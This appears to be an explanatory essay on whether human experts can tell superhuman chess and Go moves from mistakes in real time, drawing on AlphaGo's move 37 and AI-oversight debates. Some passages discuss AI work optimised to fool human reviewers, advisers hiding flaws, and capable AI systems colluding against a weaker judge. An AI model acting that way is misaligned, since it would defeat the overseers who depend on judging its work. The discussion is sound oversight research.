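# Whether human experts can tell superhuman moves from mistakes in real time

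## What it means to judge a stronger player's move in real time

Computer programs play chess and Go far better than any person does. IBM's Deep Blue beat the world chess champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997. AlphaGo, a Go program from the London company DeepMind, beat Lee Sedol, one of the best players of the time, by four games to one in March 2016, and beat the top-ranked Ke Jie by three games to none a year later. Experts who comment live on games like these repeatedly have to say whether a move that no strong human would choose is a discovery or a blunder. Move 37 of AlphaGo's second game against Lee is the famous example. People who must approve or reject the work of AI systems more capable than themselves face the same difficulty, usually with less information to judge by.

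An *engine* is a program that plays a board game and scores positions. A *superhuman move* is a good move, chosen by a system stronger than any human, that strong humans would not have chosen. A *mistake* is a move that clearly lowers the mover's chance of winning against best play, whoever makes it. A *live verdict* is an expert's stated judgment of a move before learning how the game ended or how an engine scores the position.

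### The games and the ratings

In Go, two players take turns placing black and white stones on the intersections of an empty 19-by-19 grid. Stones never move, but a player who completely surrounds a group of enemy stones captures it and removes it from the board. At the end, each player gets a point for every intersection they occupy or surround. White, who plays second, also gets a bonus called komi, typically 7.5 points (Wu, 2019, *Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go*). The half point prevents ties, and the margin of victory doesn't matter.

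Chess players try to trap the enemy king, which is called checkmate. A win scores one point, a draw half a point and a loss nothing, and many games between strong players are drawn. Chess and Go are both too big to work out in full. In *Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search*, the paper that introduced AlphaGo, Silver, Huang and colleagues (2016) estimate that chess has about 35 legal moves per position and lasts about 80 moves, while Go has about 250 legal moves per position and lasts about 150 moves.

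Amateur Go players rise from about 30 kyu to 1 kyu, then from 1 dan to 7 dan, and a gap of one rank is worth roughly one free move at the start of the game. Professionals have a separate scale from 1 dan to 9 dan, with ranks so close together that the whole scale spans perhaps two or three free moves. Because 9 dan is the highest rank, it includes both world champions and professionals who would lose to them most of the time.

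Chess uses Elo ratings, which predict results from the difference between two players' ratings. If one player's rating is D points higher, that player's expected score per game is 1 / (1 + 10^(−D/400)), so a gap of 400 points gives about 0.91. *Assessing Human Error Against a Benchmark of Perfection* (Anderson, Kleinberg and Mullainathan, 2016) puts most amateurs between 1000 and 2000 and the start of the world's elite somewhere above 2500, with fewer than about five people above 2800 at any time. The Computer Chess Index (2026) lists version 18 of Stockfish, a free chess engine, at between 3553 and 3665, depending on how much time the engines get. The difference between the human and engine numbers can't be taken at face value, because an Elo rating only has meaning within the pool of players who produced it, and humans and engines mostly play in separate pools. Stockfish is still clearly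 stronger than the best humans, and its developers say this is true even on old or low-end hardware.

### How an engine scores a position

A Go engine usually reports a probability of winning. Chess engines traditionally report an advantage in pawns, the least valuable piece, so +1.0 once meant "as good as being a pawn up". Scores are now less closely tied to pawns. On Stockfish's current scale, +1.0 means a 50% chance of winning, and 0.0 means equal chances for both sides and an almost certain draw. A move that takes the score from +1.0 to 0.0 therefore gives up a 50% chance of winning, even if it doesn't lose a piece.

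When a game can end in a draw, a single number is an ambiguous evaluation of a position. AlphaZero, the DeepMind program that applied AlphaGo's methods to chess, counted a draw as half a win, so its output was an expected score rather than a probability of winning. A value of one half could mean a near-certain draw or an unstable position that either side might win. The open-source engine Leela Chess Zero at first used the same convention. According to LCZero's *Win-Draw-Loss evaluation* (2020), all its networks from July 2019 onwards predict the chances of a win, a draw and a loss separately, although most chess software of the time could not display them.

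### How AlphaGo-type programs choose a move

AlphaGo combines two neural networks with a search. One of them, the *policy network*, proposes moves by assigning a probability to every legal move in a position. Most of these probabilities are close to zero. Silver and colleagues trained the network on 30 million positions from an online Go server to predict a skilled human's next move, and it was right 57% of the time.

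The *value network* estimates who will win. It was trained on another 30 million positions, each from a different game that the program had played against itself, labelled +1 for an eventual win and −1 for a loss. Its estimate is the average result if both sides keep playing as the program does, so a reading of 80% is not a forecast about Lee Sedol or any other particular opponent.

The *tree search* checks the proposals by playing out continuations, thousands of them. Each simulation starts from the position on the board and at every step follows the move with the highest value of

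Q(s, a) + u(s, a), where u(s, a) is proportional to P(s, a) / (1 + N(s, a)).

Here s is the position and a is the move. Q is the average result of the earlier simulations that went through that move, P is the probability from the policy network, and N is the number of visits so far. Early on, P dominates and the search focuses on moves that a human might play. The bonus shrinks with every visit, so whether the search keeps choosing a move comes to depend on its results. When the search reaches a new position, the program scores it and uses the score to update the averages along the path. In the strongest version, the score gives equal weight to the value network and to a fast playout to the end of the game. When the search stops, AlphaGo plays the move with the most visits.

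When this program plays a move that its own policy network rated as very unlikely for a human, its search has already checked the move extensively, which is a reason not to condemn it for strangeness alone. The move could still be bad, because the search covers a tiny part of the tree, and a value network that misjudges a certain kind of position will repeat the error across many simulations. An expert at the board sees the move but none of these numbers. Later versions moved further from human habits. Andy Okun, reporting for the American Go Association from the 2017 match against Ke Jie, relayed David Silver's account that the new AlphaGo had trained both networks on games its predecessors played against themselves.

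### Why a safe half point beats a risky fifty

AlphaGo's training used a reward of +1 for a win and −1 for a loss, whatever the margin. In a blog post written just after the Lee match, Irpan (2016) discussed a popular example in which one move wins by 1 point 90% of the time and another wins by 10 points 80% of the time. AlphaGo picks the first because it compares only the chances of winning, so the margin matters only when it affects those chances.

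Rewarding a program directly for its winning margin makes it weaker. Morandin, Amato and colleagues (2018) explain in *SAI, a Sensible Artificial Intelligence that plays Go* that the search averages over many continuations, so a small chance of a huge win can outweigh a large chance of winning by half a point. In an invented example, a quiet move wins by half a point 95% of the time and otherwise loses by half a point, for an average margin of +0.45. A wild move wins by 40 points 60% of the time and otherwise loses by 10, for an average of +20. A program that maximised the average margin would play the wild move and lose 40% of the time instead of 5%.

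The drawback is that these programs play oddly when they are ahead. Morandin and colleagues note that they choose suboptimal moves and often win by very little, and Okun mentions that AlphaGo won the first game of its match against Ke Jie by only half a point. Human players count territory, so a program that gives up three points appears to them to be slipping. Sometimes the program has given up those points for safety. At other times nearly every sensible move wins, and the program's objective doesn't distinguish a tidy move from a sloppy one. Neither case is a mistake as defined above, because the chance of winning has not fallen. KataGo, the engine Wu built, is a partial exception because it gets some extra reward for a larger margin, which makes it more useful to people analysing their own games.

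### Four possible outcomes of a live verdict

A move is a mistake or it isn't, and the expert objects or doesn't.

| | Expert calls it a mistake | Expert lets it pass |
|---|---|---|
| **The move is a mistake** | Hit | Miss |
| **The move is good** | False alarm | Correct approval |

The *hit rate* is the share of real mistakes that the expert calls mistakes. It means little on its own, since anyone can reach 100% by objecting to every move. The *false-alarm rate*, the share of sound moves that the expert calls mistakes, is also not enough, since an expert who trusts the engine completely has a rate of zero but catches no mistakes. Judging the expert requires both rates and the *base rate*, which is how often the system makes mistakes.

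Superhuman moves are in the bottom row, and false alarms are probably especially common among them. *Innovations of AlphaGo* (Baker and Fan, 2017) describes a game in which AlphaGo placed six stones along the second line from the edge, which a Go saying associates with "only defeat". The stones gained just four points of territory and made White stronger. Baker and Fan write that most players would instantly reject the idea. AlphaGo then wore down White's position from both ends and reached a winning advantage.

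### Three tasks that look alike

Judging a single move, judging who is ahead, and judging which player is stronger are different skills. People often confuse them, and can easily credit an expert with one skill on the evidence of another.

Strength is the easiest to judge, given enough games, because even a spectator who knows nothing about Go can read the score of a match. Silver and colleagues note that a gap of 230 Elo points corresponds to a 79% chance of winning, so the weaker player still wins about one game in five, but a long match will usually show who is stronger.

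Saying who is ahead takes skill but only one estimate, and late in a game of Go a professional can often count the score. Judging a move takes two estimates, one of the position after the move and one of the position after the best alternative, and the difference between them is often small. An expert who can judge winning chances to within ten percentage points can see that Black leads by 80 to 20, but not that the last move lowered Black's chances from 80 to 74 percent, unless the errors in the two estimates happen to cancel. The expert also has to think of the best alternative, which for a superhuman player may be another move no human would consider.

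A person can know that AlphaGo is the stronger player and correctly judge that it is winning, yet still not know whether its last move was good.

### How the truth gets fixed afterwards

Every position in chess or Go has a definite result under perfect play. Anderson and colleagues use this to define an error in the strictest possible way, as a move that worsens that result for the player who makes it, for example by turning a forced win into a draw or a draw into a loss. This definition doesn't involve win percentages. Computers have solved chess positions with very few pieces and stored the results in *tablebases*, so Anderson and colleagues studied human errors in positions with at most six pieces. Go has exact solutions only for tiny boards. For nearly every position that an expert might comment on live, the true result is unavailable, and judging a move requires some substitute for it.

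The result of a game is a poor measure of any single move. A game of Go contains well over a hundred moves, and the result is a single win or loss that reflects all of them. The stronger player can also make a mistake and still win. AlphaGo's win in the second-line game is therefore weak evidence that those six stones in particular were good moves. Wu met the same problem in training KataGo, because a bare win or loss doesn't show which part of the board caused it. Wu had the network also predict the final score and which player would end up owning each point. A version without those predictions needed about 1.65 times as much training to reach the same strength.

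A better stand-in is the *reference evaluation*, a later and stronger engine's assessment of the move, which does not depend on what the players did afterwards. But it can be wrong too, and newer engines keep getting stronger. In tests by its developers, Stockfish 19 gained up to 44 Elo points on version 18 and won more than three times as many game pairs as it lost. On the Computer Chess Index, version 10, from late 2018, is rated 3129 in the fastest games and version 18 is rated 3553. By the Elo formula, version 10 would score about 8% against version 18, though it was already far stronger than any human. Assessments made with the 2018 version may therefore need rechecking. The gap between the two versions narrows with more thinking time, to 272 points on the slowest list, so a long analysis by an older engine is more reliable than a quick one by the same engine.

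Another problem is that an engine may score one move above another when both lead to the same result, and there is no clear rule for how large a gap makes the lower-scoring move an error. Anderson and colleagues give this as a reason for avoiding engines as judges. A low threshold counts harmless moves as mistakes and a high one misses real ones, so an expert's hit rate depends partly on the choice of threshold.

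Even a perfect reference evaluation would not measure how hard a move is for the opponent to answer. Two moves may both lead to a draw under best play while one sets the opponent much harder problems, and choosing that one is called *speculative play*. The same reasoning can justify a move that is objectively inferior. Suppose one move holds a draw, while another loses to a single reply that a human opponent will find one time in four, and wins otherwise. The second move scores 0.75 on average against 0.5 for the first. It is still a mistake under best play, but a commentator can correctly call it a good try against this opponent. AlphaGo's training did not specifically reward setting such traps for people, because its opponent in self-play games was always a version of itself.

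## Three views of whether experts can tell

Writers on AI safety have argued for years about whether people can judge the choices of something more capable than themselves, often using examples from chess and Go. Some think an expert who objects to a superhuman program's move is almost always wrong and can't tell when the objection is right. Others think judging moves is so much easier than playing that experts will usually judge them correctly. A third group expects quick, unaided verdicts to be poor, but thinks time, familiarity with the program or a good adviser can make experts' judgments reliable.

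### Experts cannot tell

The simplest argument for this view is that someone who could always tell whether a move was good could, with enough time, check every legal move and play a good one. That person would never make a mistake. No human plays that well, so no human can always tell good moves from bad ones.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), developed a related idea called *Vingean uncertainty*. It is named after the novelist Vernor Vinge, who planned a story about a human with amplified intelligence but never managed to write it. The page *Vingean uncertainty*, which Yudkowsky helped to write for the reference site Arbital, explains the idea with the chess computer Deep Blue. Anyone who could predict exactly where Deep Blue would move could play as well as Deep Blue by making the predicted moves. So when its programmers made it stronger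 than themselves, they could no longer foresee its exact moves, but they could still expect it to win. As a program improves, an observer becomes less sure of its next move and more sure of the final result. The page explicitly rejects the conclusion that people can know nothing about smarter minds.

The same page describes an imaginary player, RandomBlue, to show how an observer should react to a surprising move. Before each of Deep Blue's turns, the observer assigns a probability to every legal move, and RandomBlue picks its move at random using those probabilities. The observer's forecast for the next move is therefore the same for both players, but a surprise means something different in each case. An unlikely move by RandomBlue is probably a bad move picked by chance, so its opponent can expect to win sooner. If Deep Blue plays an unlikely move z, it has estimated a higher chance of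 winning with z than with any other legal move y (EU[z] > EU[y]), including the observer's favourite. The observer had thought z was unlikely to be rated highest, so z is probably better than it looked, and Deep Blue's opponent should expect a worse result than before.

A surprising move by Deep Blue is evidence of a good move only if Deep Blue's estimates are more accurate than the observer's. Arbital's *Cognitive uncontainability* points out that a program could be less competent than people overall and still search options that people handle badly. Its moves would be hard to predict without being good. An observer needs other evidence of the program's strength, such as a record of wins, before treating surprise as a sign of quality.

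An expert may fail to predict a move but still recognise that it is good once it is played, just as most people can't predict the solution to a riddle but see at once that it is right. *Cognitive uncontainability* means that a person can't foresee all the options an agent might use. In its strong form, the agent's best options depend on facts the person doesn't know, so the person wouldn't recognise them as good even when shown them. Only the strong form implies that experts will misjudge moves they can see. Arbital's example is someone in the 11th century who wants to cool a house. Running cold river water over the surfaces inside would make sense to them, but a sketch of an air conditioner would not, because they don't know the physics that makes it work.

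Yudkowsky applied the strong form to Go during AlphaGo's match with Lee Sedol. Commentators had suspected that several of AlphaGo's surprising moves in the second game, the game of move 37, were errors, but Conn (2016), in *The Human Dethroning Continues*, reported that those moves later turned out to help the program. Yudkowsky wrote in *Eliezer Yudkowsky on AlphaGo’s Wins* (2016): "The human pros thought AlphaGo was making mistakes. Ha ha." He argued that if an expert prefers move X and AlphaGo plays Y, we should conclude that X was worse than the expert thought or Y was better. Even if AlphaGo plays imperfectly, he claimed, human professionals can't detect where it falls short, just as an investor can't tell from a chart of the S&P 500 which way the index is about to move, even though share prices are sometimes wrong.

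MIRI's *AGI Ruin*, a list of dangers that Yudkowsky published in 2022, extends the argument from Go to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with broad abilities at least comparable to a human's. It argues that a system smarter than its overseers in some domain considers options they don't, and that its outputs take effect through a world they only partly understand. People therefore "cannot inspect an AGI's output to determine whether the consequences will be good". Yudkowsky adds that if people can fully work out the effects of an AI's plan before it acts, the AI must be much weaker than they are in that domain.

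That last claim is too strong for individual outputs, at least in chess. An engine can find a forced checkmate that a strong player would never have seen, and the player can then verify it by going through the opponent's possible replies, which are few when most of the moves are checks. The claim is more plausible for quiet moves whose benefits appear fifty moves later, because no short line of play shows that they work.

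Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, offers a more formal version. In *Unpredictability of AI* (2019), he claims to prove that people can't "precisely and consistently" predict the actions of a smarter-than-human system, even if they know its goals. His *On Controllability of AI* (2020) repeats the proof, which is by contradiction. If a person could accurately predict a superintelligence's decisions, that person could make the same decisions and would be equally smart. But a superintelligence is by definition smarter than any person.

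The proof rules out very little, since it is compatible with an observer who predicts nine moves out of ten. The later paper accepts that people may predict better than chance. Anyone who knows the rules of chess can predict a recapture when it is the only sensible reply, whoever is playing. The proof also concerns predicting a decision, which the paper distinguishes from comprehending or explaining one, and an expert who judges a move in real time doesn't have to predict it because it has already been played.

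The argument from perfect judgment has a similar gap, because it only excludes judges who are almost never wrong. If five of the 250 legal moves in a Go position are good and an expert judges each move correctly 95% of the time, the expert will approve an average of 4.75 good moves and 12.25 bad ones. An expert who picked at random from the approved moves would make a mistake 72% of the time and play terribly.

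Yudkowsky's side can rightly answer that accuracy on all legal moves is a poor guide to accuracy on the moves AlphaGo plays. Most of the 245 bad moves are obviously bad, and a strong program would never play them. An expert commenting on AlphaGo judges only moves that it chose after searching, so any mistakes among them are ones that thousands of simulations failed to expose.

Spectators seem to be a counterexample to this view, since millions of people enjoy games played far above their own level. Jan Leike, who worked on alignment at OpenAI, makes this point in *Why I'm optimistic about our alignment approach* (December 2022), arguing that a sport is only worth watching if most of the audience can tell who won, who is ahead and "who is making awesome moves or plays".

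But spectators at a match between humans get a lot of help. The commentators are often about as strong as the players, and much of the audience learns from them which moves were brilliant. Nobody of comparable strength was available to comment on AlphaGo, and commentators had trouble telling even who was ahead. A participant in *AlphaGo versus Lee Sedol*, a discussion on LessWrong, quoted someone who had watched one game from Google's VIP room. According to this person, about three hours in, Demis Hassabis, the head of DeepMind, passed round a phone, and the executives' smiles made it clear that they expected to win. The experts commentating in public still weren't sure. Lee resigned about half an hour later. This is one anecdote about one game, but in it spectators couldn't do what Leike says they must be able to do.

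AlphaGo lost the fourth game after some strange play, and Yudkowsky added a note saying that the loss at least partly invalidated what he had written. He now described the program as "superhuman with bugs", meaning that most of its apparently stupid moves were too clever for people to understand but a few were "actually stupid". He suggested the name *Kasparov Window* for the stage at which a program is partly superhuman but flawed enough for a human to understand, exploit and sometimes beat. He said this stage might last longer than he had thought. He kept his claims about chess, where he considered the engines to be well past this stage.

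The stock market comparison helps explain why a program can have such flaws. Visible errors in share prices tend to disappear because anyone who notices one can make money by trading on it. Self-play also corrects errors that one copy of the program can exploit in the other, but if both copies misjudge a certain kind of position, neither will exploit the mistake. Leike mentions that superhuman Go programs have simple exploits, as one would expect if some shared errors survive training. Someone who knows the exploit can see such a program going wrong, so people can recognize some mistakes even when the program is superhuman.

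### Experts usually can

Leike's essay is about a broader principle he defends, that evaluation is easier than generation. At the time, OpenAI planned to have AI systems do alignment research, the work of making AI do what people want, while humans concentrated on judging the results. The plan makes sense if people can recognise good research that they could not have produced, or would have taken much longer to produce.

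Some of Leike's examples come from mathematics. Most computer scientists believe that P ≠ NP, which means that some problems have solutions that are quick to check but not to find. Wei gives everyday examples in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier’s law*. A sudoku can take a long time to solve but very little time to check, and someone can quickly see whether a website works even if a team of engineers spent years building it.

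Leike also cites academic reviewing. Writing a paper for NeurIPS, a large machine learning conference, takes more than 1,000 hours by his estimate, and four reviewers might together spend 12 hours judging it. When two committees reviewed the same papers, they agreed on whether to accept them 77% of the time, but two committees that each accepted a random quarter of the papers would still agree 62.5% of the time. Agreement also doesn't show that the reviewers were right, since people with the same training can share the same blind spots, just as a panel of Go professionals could all call a move a blunder and be wrong.

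The mathematical examples don't carry over easily to board games. NP is by definition a class of problems whose solutions are quick to check, so it isn't evidence that solutions are usually quick to check. A completed sudoku grid contains everything needed to verify it, whereas the value of a Go move depends on how the opponent replies, how the player answers and so on for perhaps a hundred moves. Producing a candidate move is trivial, since the rules determine a short list of them. Nearly all the difficulty of playing well lies in judging the moves on that list, which is what AlphaGo's search does. The gap between judging and producing could therefore be smaller in Go than in most of the cases Leike discusses.

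Recognizing a good move is probably still easier than finding one. Human players don't examine 250 moves, and they may miss a good one because it never occurs to them. Once it is on the board, they have to consider it. The grandmasters in *Bridging the Human-AI Knowledge Gap* (2023) called one of AlphaZero's ideas very nice but "hard to spot", which suggests that they could appreciate a move they might not have found. But they knew that the suggestions came from AlphaZero, so their praise doesn't show that they could have told good suggestions from bad ones.

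John Wentworth, an independent alignment researcher, thinks that judging fails much more often than people like Leike assume. In *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano* (June 2024), he responds to Paul Christiano, another researcher, who expects people to be able to delegate a lot of work to AI. Wentworth believes that if he researched almost anything in his house in depth, such as his keyboard, chairs or refrigerator, he would find flaws that make his life worse and that he would gladly have paid to avoid. He didn't notice them when he bought the item because he didn't know what to look for, and manufacturers have little reason to fix flaws that buyers don't notice. He expects people who delegate alignment research to AI to have the same problem.

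An expert watching AlphaGo may be in the position of Wentworth's shopper. A professional who examines territory, weak groups and the safety of corners will miss a move's purpose if that purpose depends on something human theory doesn't cover. Wentworth also discusses an expensive product that needs 100 workers to do their jobs correctly. If the product fails, a worker may never learn whether their part was at fault, much as losing a game of Go doesn't show which move was to blame.

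A commenter on Wentworth's post adds that judging can be harder than producing because a producer can stay within the part of a subject they understand, while a judge has to deal with whatever someone else sends. Strong players routinely steer towards positions they know. A commentator has to judge whatever positions arise, and a superhuman program will often reach ones that no human would have entered.

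Wentworth's household examples are weaker as an objection to Leike's comparison. Leike claims that judging is *easier than* producing, which can be true even when judging is hard. Wentworth may be unable to identify the best refrigerator, but he would have much more trouble building one. This comparison may be all that matters when deciding whether to hire help, but it is not enough for deciding whether to approve a particular move. Someone who is much better at judging moves than playing them could still misjudge half of the difficult ones.

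Leike himself lists situations where the principle fails or might fail. Signing one's name is easier than telling whether a squiggle is one's signature. Evaluation may also be much harder when someone has designed the work to deceive the reviewer, or when the reviewer can't test it, as with code that might be too dangerous to run. A commenter on *A minimal viable product for alignment*, a post about an earlier version of Leike's plan, considers deception the main problem. Choosing the research that looks best to human reviewers also rewards research that fools them. This is a case of Goodhart's law, that a measure becomes unreliable once people or programs optimise for it. AlphaGo's training rewarded winning regardless of what commentators thought, so its moves didn't tend to look better than they were. In this respect, commentators on Go programs have an easier task than people who judge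 an AI trained to please them.

*Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely*, a 2023 essay by Ari Allyn-Feuer and Ted Sanders for a forecasting contest, makes the most direct claim about experts and superhuman moves. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders use AlphaZero to argue that superintelligence would be less mysterious than people expect. They write that experts can understand most of AlphaZero's chess moves, and that many of the rare exceptions become clear once the expert plays out a few variations. They accept that some moves are beyond the smartest humans.

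Allyn-Feuer and Sanders base their view on evidence about AlphaZero's style in general. It learned without human games, yet arrived at openings that people had played for centuries. It controls the centre, protects its king and attacks weaknesses, as humans do, but more effectively and consistently. *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero* (2021), which they cite, reports strong evidence that AlphaZero's neural network represents human chess concepts, some of them surprisingly complex, but describes its results as far from a complete understanding. They also point out that AlphaZero wasn't invincible, since it lost 24 of 1,200 games against Stockfish. They give no count of comprehensible and incomprehensible moves, so "most" and "rare" are their impressions.

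Their definition of "comprehensible" is also weak. An expert comprehends a move if they can give pros and cons that explain why it is one of the top candidates, even if they can't say why it is better than the alternatives. But many blunders look like top candidates too, so an expert could comprehend every move of a game in this sense and still miss every mistake. Knowing that AlphaZero chose a move also makes its good points easier to find. If the claim is true, it suggests that experts won't often be baffled, which should reduce false alarms, but it provides almost no evidence about their hit rate.

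### Experts can, with time, familiarity or help

People who hold the intermediate view can accept much of the criticism of live verdicts. A commentator has only a few minutes to judge a move, may never have seen the program play, and often has nobody stronger to ask. Each kind of help is supposed to fix a different one of these problems.

Extra time allows more calculation. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders rely on this when they say that playing out variations makes puzzling moves clear, and it should work well when a move's tactical point appears within a few turns. But Yudkowsky wrote of AlphaGo that people lack both the computing power to examine as many moves as the program and the knowledge to foresee what the moves will do. More time helps with the first problem, but an expert who lacks the knowledge might follow a line correctly for twenty moves, misjudge the final position, and become more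 confident in the same wrong verdict.

An expert who is familiar with a program should learn its habits. Yudkowsky recalls that people could once describe chess programs as bad at central strategy or too likely to move the queen, and that such descriptions stopped being useful as the programs improved. A program inside the Kasparov Window may still have weaknesses that people can learn. Experts can also learn which oddities are harmless. A commentator who knows that AlphaGo doesn't try to maximize its margin of victory won't object when it gives up three points in a won game. But a commentator who has been embarrassed several times may simply stop objecting. This will lead to fewer false alarms but more misses, and the commentator may feel wiser without being any better at telling good moves from bad ones.

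Other strong players are useful if they notice different things. If three experts are each right 70% of the time and their errors are independent, a majority vote is right 78.4% of the time. If all three always make the same errors, the vote is still right only 70% of the time. On superhuman moves, a vote could be less accurate than a single expert, because training in the same human tradition may push all the experts towards the wrong answer. If each is right only 40% of the time and their errors are otherwise independent, a majority vote is right 35.2% of the time.

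A model can help by pointing out specific flaws. *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks*, a talk by Leike, gives the example of a language model that writes an entire code base. People are bad at finding every bug in a large program, but if another model points to a possible bug, they can much more easily decide whether it is real. Leike reported in a 2022 essay that a model's critiques helped people find 50% more flaws than they found alone. He considered this surprisingly strong because the model wasn't superhuman and the task wasn't hard for people. For the same reasons, the result doesn't show how well the method works when both the model giving critiques and the work are beyond the person judging.

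In chess, the equivalent of pointing out a bug is showing a refutation, a sequence of moves that punishes the mistake. An expert can often check a refutation even if they could not have found it. If the adviser instead says that a move lowers the chance of winning by six percentage points because of its effects over the next eighty moves, the expert may have nothing to check. If they accept that number, they are relying on the adviser's judgment. An adviser's failure to find a flaw is also hard to interpret, because the move may be sound, the adviser may be too weak to find the flaw, or the adviser may be hiding something.

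All this help also depends on experts knowing when they need it. Another commenter on Wentworth's post distinguishes work that a reviewer is unsure about from flawed work that the reviewer confidently approves. A reviewer who is unsure can ask for an explanation or reject the work. The commenter thinks confident errors are rare among good reviewers, which may be true of code written by colleagues. Live commentary on a superhuman program is a harder test, because strong players can be very confident that a strange move is bad.

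### Where the views part

Yudkowsky's view implies that nearly all expert objections to a pure superhuman engine's moves are false alarms, while Allyn-Feuer and Sanders would expect most moves to cause experts no difficulty. Famous examples can't settle how often experts misjudge surprising moves, because people remember the strange moves that turned out to be brilliant and forget most of those that turned out to be ordinary or bad. A fair test would need a list of surprising moves made before anyone knew how good they were.

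Yudkowsky's advice to side with the engine could be right for either of two reasons. Experts might be unable to recognise its mistakes, or they might recognise many of them but also object to so many good moves that most of their objections are wrong. In the second case, an objection is still some evidence of a mistake and could justify a second look.

Studying the program's games should help experts judge moves in new positions if they misjudge superhuman moves because they lack knowledge they could learn, as the observer baffled by the air conditioner lacks physics. Study may help much less if the moves depend on many small considerations that nobody can put into words. Even if experts do learn, the improvement might not last, because the next version of the program can depart from human habits in new ways.

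*Do advisers help when some of them may lie?* Leike's argument depends on true criticisms being easier to confirm than false ones. In debate, two advisers argue against each other in front of a weaker judge, in the hope that each will expose the other's errors. *AGI Ruin* objects that sufficiently capable AI systems might cooperate against the judge, for example if one agrees to approve the other's harmful design in return for a share of the gains. Chess engines have no such incentives, so an experiment with misleading chess advisers has to create the dishonesty artificially.

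*Do games resemble other work?* Yudkowsky expects people to be worse at telling good work from mistakes outside games, because Go has simple rules that we know completely and the real world doesn't. Some of Leike's examples suggest the opposite, since many kinds of work produce something that people can test, while a quiet move in Go does not. *Video and transcript of talk on automating alignment* argues that even within alignment research, some parts are easier to evaluate than others. An overseer can also refuse work that is too hard to check and ask for a simpler version, which a Go commentator can't do.

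## What commentators said of AlphaGo's moves, and whether they were right

Professionals commented live on all five games between AlphaGo and Lee Sedol, played in Seoul from 9 to 15 March 2016. Michael Redmond, a nine-dan professional, analysed them for the English broadcast. His co-host, Chris Garlock, edited the American Go Association's newsletter and mostly asked the questions a less experienced viewer would ask. Kim Myungwan, also nine dan, commented on the association's channel, and other professionals commented in Korean, Chinese and Japanese. Each player had two hours, then three overtime periods of a minute each, so a commentator might have ten minutes to think about one move and a few seconds for the next. Only DeepMind's staff could see AlphaGo's running estimate of its chances of winning.

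Many of the best-known remarks about these games came from people who already knew who had won. An Younggil, an eight-dan professional, and David Ormerod reviewed the games afterwards for the website Go Game Guru. Fan Hui, a two-dan professional who had lost 5–0 to an earlier AlphaGo in October 2015, wrote commentaries with two nine-dan players, Gu Li and Zhou Ruiyang, which DeepMind published in September 2016. The commentaries include the assessments AlphaGo made during play (American Go E-Journal, 2016). These assessments are useful, but they are the program's estimates of its own position, and in game 4 they were badly wrong.

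### Move 37 as it looked at the time

AlphaGo played Black in game 2, and its move 37 was a *shoulder hit*, a stone placed diagonally next to an enemy stone on the side facing the centre. The opponent usually extends along the edge and gains territory there, while the player who made the shoulder hit gains influence over the centre. Players often do this to a stone on the third line from the edge, because the opponent then gets only a thin strip of territory. Lee's stone was on the fourth line and AlphaGo's went on the fifth, so Lee stood to get a deeper strip. Most professionals considered that too much territory to give up.

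The convention had exceptions. In a forum thread about the game, *Lee Sedol vs. Google DeepMind*, a user posting as RobertJasiek pointed out that the nine-dan professional Takemiya had played on the sixth line in a similar way, forcing opponents to take territory on the fourth. The user thought Takemiya would have approved of AlphaGo's move.

The English-language commentators did not expect the move. Sormani's *Interfacing AlphaGo* (2023), which analyses video of the broadcast, notes that their response began with "ooh". Redmond put the stone on the demonstration board, then moved it to a more ordinary point, apparently thinking that somebody had relayed the move incorrectly. His suspicion was reasonable, because Aja Huang of DeepMind was transferring the moves between AlphaGo and the real board and could have made a mistake, as the British Go Association's *Google DeepMind Challenge Match*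 (2016) explains. Quartz's *It's not a human move* reported that some people thought the move must be a glitch. People who suspect a slip or a glitch think the move is bad, but they don't necessarily think the program is weak, since they assume that a program this strong would not have chosen it.

Wired's report from Seoul quotes both commentators on the move. Redmond, a nine-dan professional, called it "a very strange move", and Garlock, the host, who was not a professional, said "I thought it was a mistake". Many retellings attribute both remarks to Redmond, which makes the evidence against experts look stronger than it is. The match's most famous live verdict of "mistake" came from Garlock, and he said it in the past tense, as a first impression he was already doubting. Redmond only called the move strange, which was correct, but his attempt to put the stone somewhere else suggests that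 he also thought at first that it was wrong.

The evidence about other professionals is weaker. Another user of the forum thread, Shenoute, had seen comments about a move that made Gu Li and other Chinese professionals laugh and call it worthy of a four- or five-dan professional, and asked whether this was the shoulder hit. This is hearsay about an unidentified move. Even if it was move 37, the remark is a mild insult, not a claim that AlphaGo had blundered.

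According to Wired, Fan Hui first found the move odd, then began to call it beautiful before anyone knew the result. His admiration therefore can't be hindsight, but he had already spent months playing against AlphaGo for DeepMind and had more reason than most to look for a purpose in a strange move. Lee took nearly fifteen minutes to reply to it.

Opinion was favourable by the end of the day. *AlphaGo Don't Care* (Kierulf, 2016) lists conventions that AlphaGo broke in this game. It played elsewhere at move 13, when professionals would first have extended at the bottom, and at move 15 it made a *peep*, a threat to cut two stones apart, much earlier than usual. Kierulf credited the "creative shoulder hit" with making the whole plan work and noted that AlphaGo ended up with ten points of territory in that area. An called the move "rare and intriguing", but also called Lee's answer "exquisite".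 Redmond later described the move as creative and unique. By then they all knew that AlphaGo had won, and as explained in the first section, a win is weak evidence that any one move was good.

*Just what are we doing when we're describing AI* (Mair, Brooker and colleagues, 2021) studies the layers of commentary on move 37 and the trouble commentators had describing it. Sormani argues that media reports of AlphaGo's "superhuman intelligence" relied on the people who presented the move on stage but left out their work. This matters when using move 37 as evidence, because most of the audience couldn't judge the move themselves and learned that it was shocking, and later that it was brilliant, from a small number of experts who influenced one another.

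### What later engines make of move 37

People often misunderstand the much-quoted figure of one in ten thousand for this move. *Hybrid social learning in human-algorithm cultural transmission* correctly gives it as AlphaGo's estimate of the chance that a human player would make the same move. It doesn't measure the chance of winning or how good the move was. The estimate came from a network trained on the games of strong amateurs on an internet server, so it isn't really a forecast about professionals either.

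Analysts have since checked the move with KataGo, David Wu's much stronger engine. AI Sensei's *AlphaGo vs Lee Sedol (Game 2)* (2019) found that KataGo would have made one other exchange of moves first and then played the same shoulder hit. Wu later looked at the position with a recent KataGo network. Its policy, which is its first guess before any search, gave the move a probability of about 25%.

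That 25% and AlphaGo's one in ten thousand measure different things. AlphaGo's policy network predicted what a human would play, while KataGo's learns to predict which moves its own search will favor. The 2,500-fold difference therefore doesn't measure an improvement in the move, but the two figures together suggest that the move was very unusual for people and fairly natural for a modern engine.

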